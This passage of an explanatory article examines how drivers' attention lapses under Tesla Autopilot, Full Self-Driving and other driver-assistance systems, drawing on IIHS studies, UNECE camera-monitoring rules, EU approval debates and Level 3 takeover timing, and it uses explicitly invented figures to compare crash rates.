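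The second experiment followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. At the time, the car checked attention only by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every 3 miles. The driver already had a hand on the wheel for about half of them. The rate of first warnings rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate of warnings that escalated because the driver responded too slowly fell by 64%.

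The second figure mainly reflects drivers learning when to nudge the wheel. As the weeks passed, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of the warnings. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked a driver out for the rest of the trip.

An earlier study suggests that the effect depends on how much the car does. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports on drivers using adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but does not steer. Drivers of a Range Rover Evoque looked at or picked up a phone more often with the system on, and increasingly so as they got used to it, but they did not text more. Unlike drivers using Pilot Assist, they also did not take both hands off the wheel more often.

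These studies are small, and drivers chose when to switch the systems on. They may have done so on quiet stretches where they would have picked up a phone anyway, although that would not easily explain the growth over the month. The cars are also several years old, and Tesla has since begun monitoring drivers with a cabin camera. Most importantly, the researchers measured behaviour, not crashes. A phone is probably less dangerous in a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead, so the risk figures for texting while driving unaided cannot simply be applied to these systems.

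The design of the system may also matter. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, stay on. In a survey of 1,260 owners, described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Drivers who have to reactivate the system after every correction may be reluctant to make one. But these are self-reports, and different kinds of people may buy different brands.

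### Where drivers look in a simulator

A simulator can separate the effect of automation from the effect of a second task. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 34 people sat in a real Peugeot 308 in front of a wraparound screen and wore eye-tracking glasses. The car switched between manual driving and simulated Level 3 automation along a route with roadworks and traffic jams. Participants had no phone task and were supposed to stay focused on the drive.

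Drivers spent about the same share of their time looking through the windscreen in automated mode as in manual mode. The model's estimate was slightly higher for automation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In automated mode, they looked about 1.6 times as long at the tablet that displayed the car's status and a third as long at the speedometer.

By contrast, Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze to the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. One likely reason for the difference is that Pipkorn's participants had other tasks to do. If so, automation mostly allows drivers to look away when they have a reason to, such as using a phone.

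The simulator result offers little reassurance to owners of partially automated cars. Cai and colleagues counted glances at the scenery as well as the road, the session was too short for habits to form, and people pay more attention when a researcher is tracking their eyes.

### What a cabin camera catches

Because drivers can learn to satisfy a steering-wheel sensor, regulators increasingly rely on cameras that follow the driver's eyes and head. UNECE requires a car to respond in stages if its driver looks away from the road. The times below are the latest allowed for each stage.

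| Time looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered at 55 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 123 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 197 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control | 320 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a stop | 443 m |

This would catch someone asleep or absorbed in a film, but it would miss many dangerous glances. In the SHRP 2 data, risk changed most noticeably at 2.7 and 3.7 seconds, well before the first warning. The Tempe operator's last glance lasted 5 seconds, so a system that waited that long would have warned her just as she looked up. But it would have warned her repeatedly during the 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip, which might have changed what she did next.

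A driver can also reset the clock by looking up briefly. The regulation sets a minimum of 200 milliseconds before the car may treat the driver as attentive again. Manufacturers must have a way of dealing with repeated short glances, but they decide the details.

Even perfect eye tracking would not detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, like those doing sums in the study of Google's voice assistant. Drivers can also fool the camera. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla owners have used sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes one who hung a $20 bill over the lens. According to Motor1, IIHS rated driver monitoring poor at nearly all of the 14 carmakers it assessed.

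### Texting in a Tesla

In November 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the company was almost comfortable letting people text while using Full Self-Driving, since many drivers "already do" (Storyboard18). The next month, when a user asked whether the latest version allowed it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Texting while driving was illegal in 49 states, and Tesla could not change that. Full Self-Driving also remained a Level 2 system, so the person texting was still the driver.

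Musk's argument has some force. If some people will text whatever the law says, they are probably safer in a car that brakes by itself. But this assumes that the system does not lead them to text more. Suppose, as in the first section, that drivers use a phone for 5% of their miles and that this triples their risk. Their average risk is then 1.10 times that of a phone-free driver. If the system raises phone use to 15% of miles, the average stays at or below 1.10 only if phone use multiplies the risk by less than about 1.7 while the system is on, which means the system must remove about two-thirds of the extra danger. Automatic braking might achieve that, but Musk offered no evidence in his remarks that it does.

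In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked the US transportation secretary what regulators would do about Tesla drivers who sleep at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported the letter. It cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted that year. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but they don't show how often, because people post the most striking clips. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car judges them to be drowsy. A tired driver who follows that advice has to supervise a machine, which requires more vigilance than driving.

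NHTSA had dealt with inattentive drivers before, when Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on attention. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026, it escalated a separate investigation, of about 3.2 million cars, into whether the system detects obstacles and warns drivers in time when visibility is poor. Both investigations concern the software's mistakes, which are most likely to cause a crash when the driver has stopped watching.

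### Hands off in Europe

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed new rules for Level 2 systems. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), cars may now start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel on motorways while a camera checks that they are looking ahead, but must keep their hands on the wheel everywhere else.

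The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, opposes the rules. It argues that drivers pay less attention as the system becomes more capable, that a person looking at the road may be thinking about something else, and that the driver remains legally responsible for a system that does most of the driving. It also points out that the EU has no central agency to collect reports of crashes involving these systems and investigate them, whereas US manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA.

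The main argument for the rules is that having hands on the wheel is a poor sign of attention. Autopilot's wheel sensor flagged some drivers whose hands were on the wheel, and others learned to satisfy it without paying attention. A camera measures attention more directly. UNECE also argues that assistance reduces drivers' workload, and it relies on audits, road tests and monitoring after sale to find problems. ETSC's objection about wandering minds applies equally to hands-on driving. A hand on the wheel might still save time in an emergency, but the IIHS studies did not test that.

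ETSC's argument about evidence is stronger. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after 18 months, 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and checks against more than 400 requirements, according to Popa. Drivers must pass a quiz before switching it on. But the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, and five other countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September without doing their own tests. Human drivers in the IIHS study of Waymo had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so they would have had only about four over the distance Tesla drove. That is too few to show whether a driver using the system is safer than an ordinary driver.

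The next decision is for the whole EU. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned in April that a vote could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, going beyond the January rules. Italy's support in November brought Tesla to 12 of the 27 member states, three short of the number needed (Prior, 2026). The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the meeting has moved to 15 December. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first. A Swedish transport authority has recommended voting against approval unless Tesla stops the system from exceeding speed limits (Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to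 Road Safety, Survey Finds*, 2026).

### Level 3 and the takeover request

At Level 3, glancing at a phone is no longer a lapse in attention, and the risk shifts to the moment when the car prompts the driver to take over again.

When the car asks the driver to take over, the driver has to look up, find out what is happening and act. In a simulator, Cai and colleagues found that people looked at the tablet more than five times as much during takeovers as during automated driving, and looked through the windscreen about a third less. This was partly because the car made the request on the tablet. A badly designed request can therefore draw the driver's eyes away from the road when they need to return to it.

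Monk and colleagues treated 6 seconds of looking at the road as enough to regain a full picture of the traffic. With another second to react to the takeover request, a driver needs about 7. If a car's sensors detect a closed lane 150 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 8.4 seconds at 40 mph but in 6.1 at 55 mph. At 55 mph the driver has too little time, so the car must start slowing down or steer past the closure itself. A takeover request is useless at any speed when a child runs into the road. A Level 3 system should therefore meet the attentive-driver benchmark on its own in sudden emergencies, and rely on the human only for problems it can predict well in advance.

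Cars with several driving modes add the risk that the driver is wrong about which one is on. In 2026, San Francisco 49ers head coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Full Self-Driving for years, bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing that the system was engaged. The car veered into oncoming traffic, and Shanahan suffered broken bones and a concussion. UNECE requires Level 2 systems to display their status in a way that drivers cannot confuse with that of an automated driving system, but this doesn't help drivers who don't look at the display.

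### Judging the driver and the car together

The safety of partial automation depends on how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it. The table uses invented figures for both and assumes that every missed mistake causes a crash. In the invented city, average drivers crash once every 250,000 miles, and attentive drivers about once every 375,000.

| Software makes a dangerous mistake every | Supervisor misses | The pair crashes every |
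|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 mistake in 250 | 250,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 mistake in 20 | 200,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 mistake in 250 | 2,500,000 miles |
| 100,000 miles | 3 mistakes in 10 | 333,000 miles |

The software in the second row is ten times as good as in the first, but the driver and software together crash more often because the driver no longer pays close attention. In the last row, the software is 100 times as good, and the pair crashes less often than the average driver but not less often than the attentive one. If the driver stays as vigilant as in the first row, better software makes the pair far safer, so monitoring the driver deserves as much scrutiny as improving the software.

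Partial automation should therefore be judged by the crash rate of the driver and software together. That rate should be lower than that of similar people driving the same roads unaided, and ideally lower than that of attentive drivers. Testing the software alone would miss the driver's inattention. The combined crash rate, however, cannot show that the software is ready to drive without a person, because it leaves out the software's mistakes that the driver caught.

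The drivers in such a comparison also need to be ordinary owners who have had the car for months. The IIHS volunteers changed their habits within four weeks, so a trial that lasts only a few days or uses professional test drivers would measure drivers who are more attentive than those who use the system in everyday driving.
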